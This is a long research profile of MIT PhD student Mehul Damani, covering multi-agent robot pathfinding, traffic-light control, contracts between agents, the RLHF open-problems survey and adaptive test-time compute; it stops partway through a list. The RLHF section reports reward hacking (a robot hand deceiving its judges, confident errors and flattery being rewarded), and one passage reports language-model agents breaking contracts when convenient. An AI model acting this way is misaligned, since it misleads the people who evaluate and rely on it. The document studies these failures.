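# Mehul Damani: career and research, from multi-agent reinforcement learning to calibrated language models

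## Education, robotics research and the move to MIT

Mehul Damani is a PhD student in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on reinforcement learning for language models under Jacob Andreas, whose group studies language and machine learning. His most visible project so far is RLCR, a method for training a language model to report how sure it is of each answer (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*).

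Damani worked in mechanical engineering and robotics before moving to language models. His earlier papers are about warehouse robots, trains and traffic lights. In both these papers and his later work, one difficulty is that training on a reward makes a system good at earning that reward, even when the reward leaves out something people wanted.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses each action using a policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high total reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents act in the same environment and affect one another's rewards.

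A single controller for the whole team is hard to scale because the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of robots. Eight robots with five possible moves each have 390,625 joint moves at every step. Letting each agent decide for itself avoids this problem, but a policy that earns one agent a high reward may be bad for the team. Damani's robotics papers mostly take the second approach and look for ways to make the agents cooperate.

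### Singapore

Damani studied mechanical engineering, with a minor in mathematics, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore from 2018 to 2022, and graduated with the highest class of honours. The earliest student work on his résumé involved hardware. At Temasek Labs, where he worked from June 2019 to February 2020, he launched a high-altitude balloon in Malaysia to collect data from near space, and recovered it. From September 2019 to April 2020 he also worked at the university's Satellite Research Centre, where he modelled the drift and bias of sensors meant for a satellite's attitude control system, which keeps the satellite pointed the right way.

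In April 2020 he became a research intern with Guillaume Sartoretti, who runs the Multi-Agent Robotic Motion Lab (MARMot) at the National University of Singapore. The internship lasted until July 2022 and led to five papers with Sartoretti.

### PRIMAL2: pathfinding without a central planner

The paper he led there, *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo et al., 2020), is about multi-agent pathfinding, the problem of getting many robots across a shared floor without collisions. In the one-shot version, each robot has one destination, and the usual measure is makespan, the time until the last robot arrives. Warehouses rarely work like that, since a robot that finishes one job gets another. *PRIMAL2* therefore concentrates on the lifelong version, where each robot receives a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one. The measure for this version is throughput, the average number of goals the team reaches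 per time step.

A planner is a program that searches for collision-free paths for the whole team. Rerunning it whenever a robot gets a new goal is slow for large teams, because new goals can arrive at nearly every step and planning time grows exponentially with the number of robots. Sartoretti's laboratory already had an alternative in *PRIMAL* (2018), in which every robot chooses its own moves from local information. It did well in open spaces but badly in crowded, structured ones. PRIMAL2 extends it to maps full of corridors only one robot wide.

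The floor is a grid, and at each step a robot moves one cell in one of four directions or waits. It sees an 11-by-11 square around itself, which the network receives as a stack of maps:

- Four maps mark obstacles, nearby robots, those robots' goals and the robot's own goal if it is in view. Separate numbers give the direction and distance to that goal at all times.
- One map gives the length of the shortest path to the goal from every free cell in view, ignoring other robots.
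- Three maps predict where the neighbours will be one, two and three steps ahead, on the assumption that each takes its shortest path as if it were alone.
- Three maps describe corridors. Two give the displacement between a corridor's ends, and the third puts a 1 at an entrance if a robot inside is heading out through it.

A robot loses 0.3 points of reward for every step it spends away from its goal, loses 2 for a collision and gains 5 on arrival. With this reward alone, the robots learned to take their own shortest paths and ignore the others, even where giving way would have earned all of them more. The researchers therefore added two kinds of instruction.

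One is imitation, which is used in about half of the training episodes. In these, a planner called ODrM\* computes paths for the whole team together, and the network learns to assign high probability to the planner's moves. In the other half, the robots follow their own policy and RL adjusts it. A second output of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. RL makes a move more likely if its reward plus the critic's slightly discounted estimate for the new situation exceeds the critic's estimate for the old one.

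The other is a pair of traffic rules. A robot must not enter a corridor while another is coming the opposite way, and it must not turn back inside a corridor unless there is a deadlock. Breaking a rule counts as an invalid move, like driving into a wall, and a separate supervised loss directly lowers the probability of invalid moves. The researchers found that this worked better than a penalty in the reward. Whether a move is valid depends only on the present situation, whereas RL spreads credit and blame along a whole sequence of moves. By the end of training, the robots chose valid moves more than 99.5% of the time. People chose these conventions, though, and the robots learned only to follow them.

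Training used only eight robots per world and took about half a day on one workstation, compared with ten days for the original PRIMAL. Because every robot runs the same network on a view of fixed size, the team can grow without changes to the network. The authors tested teams of 4 to 1,024 robots on grids 20 to 160 cells wide, with obstacles covering 30% or 65% of the floor and typical corridor lengths of 1, 10 or 20 cells. They ran 50 tests for each feasible combination and also tested up to 2,048 robots on public benchmark maps.

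In the one-shot tests, all the methods succeeded about equally often with up to 16 robots. The planners, which had 60 seconds per problem, were slightly ahead between 16 and 128. Beyond that, their success rates fell sharply and PRIMAL2 overtook them; ODrM\* found no solutions at all for 512 robots or more. A run counted as a success only if every robot arrived, which is a harsh standard for a method with no central control. When only 95% of the robots had to arrive, PRIMAL2's success rate stayed almost flat as teams grew, because the failures were often caused by a few robots going round in loops. But PRIMAL2's paths were typically 25% to 50% longer than ODrM\*'s in teams of up to 32, and 75% to 125% longer in teams of 64 to 256.

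The strongest rival in the lifelong tests was windowed PBS, a planner that resolves conflicts only a few steps ahead. With 128 to 512 robots, it reached 1.95 goals per step on the benchmark warehouse maps, compared with 1.49 for PRIMAL2, and 1.08 on the mazes, compared with 0.55. With 1,024 robots or more, windowed PBS always timed out, while PRIMAL2 reached 3.36 in the warehouses, compared with 2.10 for the original PRIMAL. The paper describes PRIMAL2's throughput as comparable to that of centralised planners, which is reasonable for the warehouses but generous for the mazes. PRIMAL2's speed is a better argument for it, since it generally replans in under a second, while windowed PBS could need a minute for a large team.

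Leaving out the corridor rules made almost no difference with up to 64 robots but reduced throughput by roughly 10% in larger teams.

Learned policies stayed behind the best planners for years afterwards. In August 2026 the same laboratory, without Damani, published a successor. *PRIMAL3* (Chengyang He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) matches leading planners' success rates on random maps and coordinates up to 100,000 agents by relying more heavily on planning. During training, a planner intervenes where the policy is uncertain, and at run time a priority scheme from classical planning repairs moves that would collide.

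### Trains and traffic lights

A competition in 2020 had already compared learning with planning, and one did far better than the other. The competition used Flatland, a simplified railway on a grid that the Swiss Federal Railways developed with the contest platform AIcrowd. The railway was interested because a breakdown forces a dispatcher to reschedule many trains at once, and solving that problem in full is too slow for live traffic. In *Flatland Competition 2020*, Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021) explain that entries had to bring as many trains as possible to their stations as quickly as possible. Trains could not reverse, so two that met head-on blocked the line for the rest of the run, and random breakdowns stopped trains for 20 to 50 steps. Each run earned a score between 0 and 1, and an entry's total was the sum over all the runs it could get through in eight hours.

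The winning team used classical planning. It ranked the trains, planned a path for each in turn around the paths already fixed, then repeatedly replanned small groups to cut total travel time. It scored 297.5 and got 98.6% of trains to their stations. The best RL entry scored 214.2 and got 78.5% of trains to their stations. Damani, Sartoretti and Zhiyao Luo came fourth among the RL entries, with a score of 127.9 and 66.4% of trains arriving.

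Their entry built on PRIMAL. Trains made decisions only when approaching a junction, and a traffic light at each cluster of connected switches let in one train at a time. The three considered the lights the most effective component. They had written the rule for the lights by hand and planned to develop a learned controller later.

Even before most of its refinements, the winners' basic version scored 282.6, about a third more than the best RL entry. Laurent and colleagues concluded that RL was "still a considerable distance away" from the planners, which can search over the positions of all trains together. This helps in Flatland because one deadlock can set off a chain of others. The rules also suited planners, since every entry had access to the complete state of the railway and ten minutes of computation before each run. They gave less advantage to a method like PRIMAL2, whose strength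 is making fast decisions from local information.

Traffic signals are a more natural fit for local control, and Damani worked on two papers about them. *SocialLight* (Goel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes each junction an agent that chooses among eight combinations of green lights. Each agent's own reward depends on the queues in its incoming lanes, so an agent trained only on that reward may move the jam to the next junction. Adding the neighbours' rewards to its own discourages this, but the sum also depends on the neighbours' decisions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the agent's own choice.

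SocialLight estimates that contribution by asking what would have happened had the junction chosen differently while its neighbours did the same. A critic network predicts Q, the long-run reward of the neighbourhood, from the traffic and everyone's choices. The junction's credit is then

Q(its choice, neighbours' choices) − average of Q over the choices it might have made, with neighbours' choices fixed.

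The average weights each alternative by how likely the policy was to pick it. If the critic predicts −12 for the actual choice and −15 on average, the junction gets a credit of 3. The idea comes from an earlier method, COMA, whose critic takes in the states and actions of all agents and becomes very hard to train as teams grow. SocialLight's critic takes in only a junction and its direct neighbours, so it does not get bigger as more junctions are added.

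Training was unstable in this form, probably because the critic is very inaccurate at the start. The revised estimate relies more on observed rewards. It is the reward the neighbourhood received, plus the discounted average term for the next moment, minus the average term for the present one. These estimates are then blended over several steps.

The clearest test of the idea is a simulated grid of 25 junctions, where trips took an average of 310 seconds with SocialLight and 386 seconds with the same learning algorithm when it just added up the neighbours' rewards. On traffic data from a part of New York with 196 junctions, average travel time with SocialLight was 22% and 25% lower than with the best rival method in two traffic patterns. Gains were smaller on the maps of Jinan and Hangzhou, which have 12 and 16 junctions, and three rival methods did better in one Hangzhou pattern. All these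 tests were simulations with identical junctions, so they are weak evidence of how SocialLight would perform in a city whose junctions vary.

### To MIT and language models

From January 2021 to August 2022, alongside the work in Singapore, Damani was a remote research intern in Lerrel Pinto's Robot Learning Lab at New York University. He worked on automatic curricula for goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal, such as "move the block here", as part of their input. A curriculum decides which goals an agent should practise and in what order, so that it gets tasks it can learn from. Damani's publications page lists no paper with Pinto from this period.

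He started his PhD at MIT in August 2022 and later changed groups. His first-year entry in the *CSAIL Alliances Student and Postdoctoral Profile Book* (CSAIL is MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory) lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell as his primary adviser and the Algorithmic Alignment Lab as his group. He was still working on multi-agent RL, which he aimed to improve with better curricula and reward design, among other things. One side project tested whether RL agents would form dominance hierarchies like those in animal groups.

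By Damani's second year, Andreas was his adviser. Damani wrote on his homepage at the time that his goal was to build capable RL systems "aligned with human values and goals". He wanted to use the common-sense knowledge in language models to guide RL agents, and still listed warehouses and traffic signals among the applications that interested him. Andreas's Language and Intelligence Group works on models that learn language from less data, using language to instruct and build other systems, and explaining in words what neural networks do, according to MIT CSAIL's *Jacob Andreas*.

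Damani's papers reflect his change of adviser. Those from 2023 and 2024 include one on formal contracts between agents and a large survey of the problems with training on human feedback, both written with Hadfield-Menell and his student Phillip Christoffersen. From 2025 the papers are about language models. They cover how much computation to spend on a question, brief extra training when the model is used, learning new tasks in sequence, and confidence. Andreas co-wrote most of these, Idan Shenfeld four, and Isha Puri and Yoon Kim three each.

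The table lists the main papers. AAMAS is a conference on multi-agent systems; NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are machine-learning conferences.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Damani's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *PRIMAL2* | IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters | 1st of 4, equal with Luo |
| 2021 | *Flatland Competition 2020* | NeurIPS 2020 competition track | 22nd of 27 |
| 2022 | *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* | Current Robotics Reports | 2nd of 5 |
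| 2023 | *SocialLight* | AAMAS | 3rd of 4 |
| 2023 | *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Transactions on Machine Learning Research | 17th of 32 |
| 2024 | *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* | AAMAS | 3rd of 4 |
| 2025 | *Learning How Hard to Think* | ICLR | 1st of 5 |
| 2025 | *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* | ICML | 2nd of 8 |
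| 2026 | *Beyond Binary Rewards* | ICLR | 1st of 7, equal with Puri |
| 2026 | *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* | ICLR workshop | 2nd of 4 |
| 2026 | *Reaching Beyond the Mode* | preprint | 2nd of 6 |

Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but in this field the first author usually led the work. Of these papers, Damani is sole first author on *Learning How Hard to Think* and shares first authorship on PRIMAL2 and *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

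In the summer of 2025 Damani supervised an undergraduate intern in Andreas's group who worked on uncertainty estimation in language models, according to MIT's profile *André Braga*. Damani's résumé, whose latest dated entries are from 2023, lists two internships, both at university laboratories, one in Singapore and one in New York. In April 2026 *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, still described him as a PhD student. His profile in the CSAIL book gives June 2027 as his graduation date.

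## Early work at MIT: contracts between agents and the limits of human feedback

SocialLight trained each junction on its neighbours' rewards as well as its own. This is easy when one city owns all the lights, but much harder when the agents have different owners. For example, nobody can make one company train its self-driving cars to reduce delays for another company's cars. Two of Damani's early papers at MIT, both with Hadfield-Menell and Christoffersen, are about getting selfish agents to cooperate in such cases.

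A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting against the common good, so that everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent then scores higher by defecting whether the other agent cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so two selfish agents end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

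### Formal contracts

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) apply a remedy from economics. Before they act, the agents can agree on a contract, a rule that moves reward between them under stated conditions. Signing is optional, but a signed contract is binding. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract cannot create reward.

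Suppose the two agents in the example sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 3 points. Each agent then faces these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Defect | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 2 points would have worked, because an agent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. If the contract works, both agents cooperate and neither has to pay. Both have a reason to sign, since each can expect 3 points with the contract and only 1 without it.

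The main theorem extends this to Markov games, which run over many steps, with each new situation depending on the previous one and on what all the agents do. With a rich enough set of possible contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game is socially optimal, meaning that the agents' total reward is as high as it can be. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could do better by changing its own strategy at any point the game might reach.

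The reason is easiest to see when one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse it. The others will accept any contract that leaves them slightly better off than they would be without one. The proposer can keep everything above that, so it does best by making the total as large as possible. In the example, it could raise the penalty for defecting to 4 points and demand 1.9 points from the other agent whenever both cooperate. It would then get 4.9 points and the other agent 1.1, and the total would still be 6. The theorem therefore guarantees an efficient outcome, but that outcome may be very unfair.

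It also rests on strong assumptions. The agents must be able to see the full state of the game and to sign the contract that would solve their problem. When agents see only part of the state, Haupt and colleagues prove the weaker result that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward.

An equilibrium describes what perfectly rational agents would do, but agents that learn by trial and error may never find it. An agent cannot tell what a contract is worth until it has some experience of how everyone behaves under it. A richer set of contracts includes better ones but takes longer to explore. Haupt and colleagues address this with a training method called MOCA, inspired by multi-objective RL, in which an agent learns to handle many reward functions. This approach suits contracts because each one in effect gives the agents a new reward function. The researchers tested MOCA in single-move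 games and in simulations of traffic, pollution control and the use of a shared resource.

Damani joined this project after it had started. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* first went online in August 2022, the month he began his PhD. The version published at the AAMAS conference in 2023 had three authors, and he was not one of them. It already contained the definition of a contract, the main theorem and experiments with two, four and eight agents. The extended version, which Damani co-wrote, added the result on partial information and appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2024.

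### Contracts between language-model agents

In the workshop paper *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on agents controlled by a language model, using an adapted version of Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The agents first negotiated a contract in ordinary English, then played, revising their plans in response to feedback from the game and from a judge that assessed how the contract applied. According to a 2023 note of the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, part of the motivation was the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which fairly simple trading programs interacted disastrously.

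In one test, two agents called Gizmo and Glitch mined iron and diamonds, which were worth different amounts to each of them. Without a contract, each took whatever it could. With one, Gizmo took the iron, worth 48 emeralds to it, and Glitch took the diamonds, worth 30 to it. The contract also had Gizmo pay Glitch some emeralds to even things out, an amount they negotiated before mining. Gizmo offered 9, which would have left both with 39. Glitch asked for 11, citing the extra effort of mining diamonds, and Gizmo agreed, which would leave it with 37 and Glitch with 41. The agents were better at dividing the work efficiently than at bargaining over the proceeds.

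In the other test, the agents picked mushrooms that grew back only if somebody kept a river clear of slime. Contracts again improved the total. The best contract had each agent stick to a single job, and it did better than one that made them swap jobs regularly.

Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and two small domains are too few to support strong conclusions. Damani is the third of six authors. Yocum's MIT thesis (2024), advised by Hadfield-Menell, has the same title and nearly the same abstract, so the project was probably more Yocum's than Damani's.

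An obvious objection to all this work is that contracts need enforcement. Someone has to observe whether an agent defected and penalize it if it did. A simulation does both automatically. In the example above, if Gizmo could keep its emeralds, or if nobody could tell who had mined what, the agreement would have very little effect.

More recent experiments suggest that enforcement matters a lot. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected in one-off games. The researchers then tried four remedies: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players a new partner's record, letting players delegate their move to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation became even more common when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful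 models spread, so it did not depend on the models being naïve or generous. But the contract payments were part of the rules of the game, so players could not refuse to make them.

The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had to carry out their contracts themselves, and broke them when it was convenient. They also negotiated worse deals than a simple programmed strategy of making concessions, and left out contingencies that ordinary language allowed them to cover. The paper concludes that an economy of AI agents will need real institutions to make them comply.

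To enforce a contract, an outside authority also has to know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares several ways of writing the agreement, from ordinary language to more formal versions. Running a contract written in computer code settles what it requires, but the parties have to foresee and define everything that matters. Agents in these tests did poorly in asymmetric situations, where the parties start from different positions, as they do in many real contracts.

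### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Contracts are useful when each agent has a sensible reward but the rewards interact badly. In training a chatbot, the reward itself is hard to define, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reviews more than 250 papers on the method and its problems. Damani is one of 32 authors. The title page marks only Casper and Davies as equal contributors and does not specify Damani's contribution, so the arguments below are credited to the group.

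RLHF has three steps:

1. **Feedback.** People judge outputs from a language model, most often by choosing the better of two.
2. **Reward model.** A second model learns to predict these judgements by giving each output a score. In a common version, a lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer that output, and a lead of three points means 95%.
3. **Policy.** RL trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well.

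Training on human feedback is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write or define one. But the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model imitates human judges, who are an imperfect guide to what is good for people.

Casper and colleagues divide the resulting problems into tractable ones, which better methods could fix within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They count careless mistakes by evaluators as tractable, for instance, because more time and better pay would reduce them even if some remained. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. Partial remedies may also help with a fundamental problem, even though RLHF cannot fully solve it.

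#### Hard tasks

One problem that Casper and colleagues call fundamental is that people cannot judge difficult work well. In a 2022 experiment they cite, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. Other researchers found that people overlooked security holes that an AI assistant had introduced into code. If evaluators approve of work with a hidden flaw, the reward model learns to score it highly, and RL does not penalize the flaw. Casper and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models become better than their judges, because it is very hard to model the mistakes people make when assessing work beyond their ability.

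One response is to give evaluators AI assistance, and the survey covers several such proposals, including having models criticise one another's work. But in three sets of experiments, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time, and somebody must first make sure that the assistant is trustworthy. Whether the problem is "fundamental" depends partly on whether RLHF includes AI-assisted judgement or only unaided human judgement, since the broader definition leaves more room for improvement.

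#### Confident errors

People can also be misled, even about things they could in principle judge. RLHF rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so if they approve of a wrong answer because it sounds confident, training makes both the error and the confident tone more likely. This can happen without the language model having any intention to deceive.

A robotics experiment illustrates the problem. People judged from flat images whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between them and the object, where they could not tell whether it had hold of the object. Casper and colleagues call this failure tractable because the judges only lacked information. They call the general problem fundamental because what people approve of is not the same as what benefits them, however much they can see.

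The argument explains the incentive well, but in 2023 it was less clear how much of the bad behaviour RLHF caused. Language models flatter people's opinions even before RLHF, for example, and Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear how much RLHF causes this. A correlation in the original model could also be a cause. If its confident answers are right more often, the reward model may learn to reward confidence itself.

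#### Disagreement between people

A third problem is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. In three well-known projects, evaluators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard methods treat disagreement as noise around a single right answer, so when people's values conflict, the majority's preferences prevail.

Choosing between pairs also discards information about how strongly an evaluator prefers one option. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merits. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins most of the comparisons, so training favours A. Asking for scores would preserve this information, but people find scoring harder and are less consistent at it.

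The choice of evaluators also matters. About half of the evaluators in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and 68% of those in an Anthropic project were white. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because better recruitment could make the panel more representative. But members of a representative panel can still disagree. Some methods model groups of evaluators separately, but a system cannot fully satisfy groups that want incompatible things. Any way of governing a shared system has this difficulty. Casper and colleagues compare it to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but which people tend to accept more readily than the alternatives.

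#### Narrower outputs and worse calibration

The fourth problem is mode collapse, the tendency of RL to make a language model's outputs less varied. Casper and colleagues classify it as tractable. Before RLHF, a model learns to match the mix of text in its training data. RL then rewards it for putting as much probability as possible on high-scoring outputs, even if the data contained many reasonable alternatives.

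This narrowing can be an improvement. If a model is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes, answering "probably" every time is better than answering "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once. But narrowing is harmful when outputs should vary, for instance when a model writes about people and nearly always makes them the same gender.

RLHF may also damage calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in its answers, 70% of them are right. The survey's only evidence was OpenAI's report that GPT-4's calibration on question-answering got worse after RLHF. This showed that the effect was possible, but not how general it was or which part of the training caused it.

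Since the survey came out, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In mathematics and programming, this removes the human judge and much of the risk from errors that people miss or find persuasive. RLVR is of little use for a legal opinion or advice to a friend, which can't be checked this way, and it cannot settle a disagreement about values. It also doesn't reward a model for admitting doubt or for offering a second possible answer. Damani's later papers on RLCR and on training models to give several answers address those two gaps.

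### Safeguards and disclosure

Casper and colleagues want developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways, such as adversarial testing, outside audits and tools for examining a model's inner workings. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous outputs, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same outputs. Independence is hard to achieve because many of the problems with RLHF affect machine learning in general. An AI system that helps to evaluate another may well have the same blind spots.

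They also want companies to disclose more about their training, including:

- how they chose and trained the evaluators, and which outputs the evaluators saw;
- what kind of feedback they collected, and how they checked its quality;
- how the reward model handled disagreement;
- what tests they ran on the reward model and the final policy, including deliberate attempts to make them fail;
- what audits they commissioned, which failures they expect, and how they plan to monitor the system after release.

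If publishing the details could help people misuse the technology, a company could share them privately with an auditor. One early reader objected that none of this was specific to RLHF, since transparency would be just as useful for other safety methods. The survey team replied that the main benefits are general but some items on the list are specific to RLHF. That seems right, and it makes the list more useful than the general argument for openness, because a regulator could already ask a company how its reward model treats disagreement.

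Another early reader thought the survey filled a big gap, because they had mostly seen short, informal answers about the problems with RLHF and only one in-depth post. Casper and colleagues were also worried about how companies were using the method. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that popularised it, has described RLHF as a basic solution meant to help researchers get on to harder problems. It seemed to Casper and colleagues that RLHF's effect on what models can do had instead become more prominent than its effect on safety.

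Damani does not appear to have published an essay or post about RLHF. His co-authorship of the survey is reasonable evidence that he accepted its general argument in 2023, but it doesn't show which claims he found most convincing or whether he would still call the same problems fundamental.

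## Fitting computation and training to the task

The RLHF survey is about what to reward. Damani's next papers are mostly about better ways to use a trained language model or train it further. The first deals with how much computation to use on each question.

### How many answers to sample

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In best-of-k, the model writes k answers, and a scorer, such as a reward model or a set of software tests, picks the best one. Systems usually use the same k for every question, which wastes samples on questions the model nearly always gets right and on those it will never get right.

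In *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024), Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues choose k separately for each question while keeping the average fixed. Earlier researchers had shown that this could save a lot of computation, but they measured difficulty by sampling many answers to each question, which took more computation than answering it. The new method predicts difficulty before the model writes anything.

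A language model converts each question it reads into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A small neural network uses this list to estimate how much each further sample would add to the expected reward. The model has to read the question anyway, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. To train the network for mathematics, the researchers had the model answer each question 128 times and recorded how often it was right.

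If answers are simply right or wrong, the predictor only has to estimate one number, λ, the chance that a single sample is right. The chance that at least one of b samples is right is

1 − (1 − λ)^b

and the b-th sample adds λ(1 − λ)^(b−1), which is the chance that it succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose there are three questions, with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and six samples to share between them. The table shows how much each sample would add.

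| Success rate | 1st sample | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two samples each would give 0.99 + 0.51 + 0 = 1.50 expected successes. A greedy algorithm gives each sample in turn to the question where it adds the most. The first question gets two samples, the second gets four and the third gets none, for a total of 0.99 + 0.76 + 0 = 1.75. No other split does better, because each extra sample on a question adds less than the one before. The system can answer "I don't know" to a question that gets no samples.

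This is the online version of the method, and it needs a batch of questions at once because it divides a shared pool of samples among them. The offline version sets each question's budget in advance. It sorts held-out questions into bins by predicted difficulty, then allocates samples so that every question in a bin gets the same number. When a new question arrives, the system finds its bin and looks up the budget. This lets it answer without waiting for a batch, but it may use more samples than intended if users ask harder questions than the held-out ones.

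### Savings, and a failure on code

The researchers also tested routing, which means choosing between a way of answering that uses less computation and one that uses more. In one test, the choice was between a small and a large model. In the other, it was between ordinary sampling and a guided search that used about ten times as much computation per step.

| Task | Model | Result compared with equal or random allocation |
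|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathstral-7B | Same success rate with 25–50% less computation, at budgets of 8 or more samples per question |
| Code | StarCoder-15B | Clearly better below 8 samples per problem, mixed above |
| Chat, all queries | Gemma-7B | Same reward with 0–10% less computation |
| Chat, extreme queries | Gemma-7B | Same reward with 25–40% less computation |
| Routing by model size | Gemma-2B or Gemma-7B | Matched the large model while using it for 50–75% of queries |
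| Routing to guided search | Llama-2 7B | Similar reward with 25–40% fewer calls to the search |

The savings depend on how much the questions differ. For ordinary chat queries, even perfect predictions would have saved only 15–25%. The "extreme" set kept only the queries whose answers varied most or least in quality, so it shows what the method could do with a very uneven mix, which may not resemble real traffic. Routing sometimes did better than always using the option that takes more compute, because the other option occasionally gave the better answer.

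On code, the online version did worse than plain best-of-k at high budgets. The model could not solve about half of the programming problems, compared with 5% of the mathematics questions. If the predictor gives an unsolvable problem a 1% chance of success, the problem can appear worth many samples, because the predicted gain from each extra sample shrinks very slowly. By the formula above, the 100th sample has a predicted gain of 0.0037, more than the 14th sample on a problem with a 30% success rate. The offline version avoided this by putting impossible and nearly impossible problems in the same bin, and it beat best-of-k at every budget.

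A faulty checker caused a similar problem in mathematics. It rejected some correct answers, such as 25/2 when the answer key had 12.5. The predictor then rated easy questions as hard, so the online version gave them very few samples. The researchers had a second language model recheck the rejected answers. This helped a lot, but the second model accepted a few wrong answers.

The mathematics results also assume a checker that can pick the right answer out of the samples. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such a checker usually won't exist. Without one, the answer has to be chosen another way, such as by a reward model or by a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence, a method Damani later tested with RLCR. Adaptive allocation could save less computation if the scorer makes mistakes.

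Since then, developers have increasingly used extra computation to let models reason for longer before answering, and many models now offer several levels of reasoning effort. *Leaderboard*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, plots the same model at different levels, and scores typically flatten out as thinking time increases. Such diminishing returns make adaptive allocation worthwhile. A fixed effort level does not specify which questions need more work, but a reasoning model can stop early on an easy one, so part of the allocation now happens while the model is answering. The 2024 method allocates computation beforehand, which is still useful for dividing a fixed amount among many users.

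### Test-time training

Drawing more samples helps little if the model has almost no chance of finding the answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tried changing the model itself for each task. The paper lists Damani and Adam Zweiger as equal contributors.

The usual way to show a language model a new task is in-context learning, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Test-time training uses the same examples to update the weights briefly before the model answers.

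The main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two to seven example pairs in which a hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts to get every cell right.

Suppose a puzzle has three examples, A, B and C. The researchers hide the output of C, put A and B in the prompt as solved examples, and train the model to produce the hidden output. They then repeat this with the output of A hidden, and again with the output of B hidden. Reordering the examples, or flipping, rotating or recolouring all the grids in the same way, turns these into as many as 250 practice puzzles. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and the model returns to its original state afterwards.

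The model then solves several flipped or rotated versions of the real puzzle. The researchers reverse these changes in the answers and take a vote, first among the answers from each kind of transformation and then among the winners. This two-stage vote did better than a single vote over all the answers.

In tests on 80 puzzles with a one-billion-parameter model, test-time training improved accuracy about sixfold. The researchers then left out parts of the method to see what mattered:

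- Without the flips, rotations and recolourings, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles.
- Training on single input-output pairs, with no other examples in the prompt, cost 38%.
- One shared adapter for all the puzzles, instead of a new one for each, cost 24%.
- Training only on the hidden output, and not also on the outputs of the examples in the prompt, made a small difference.

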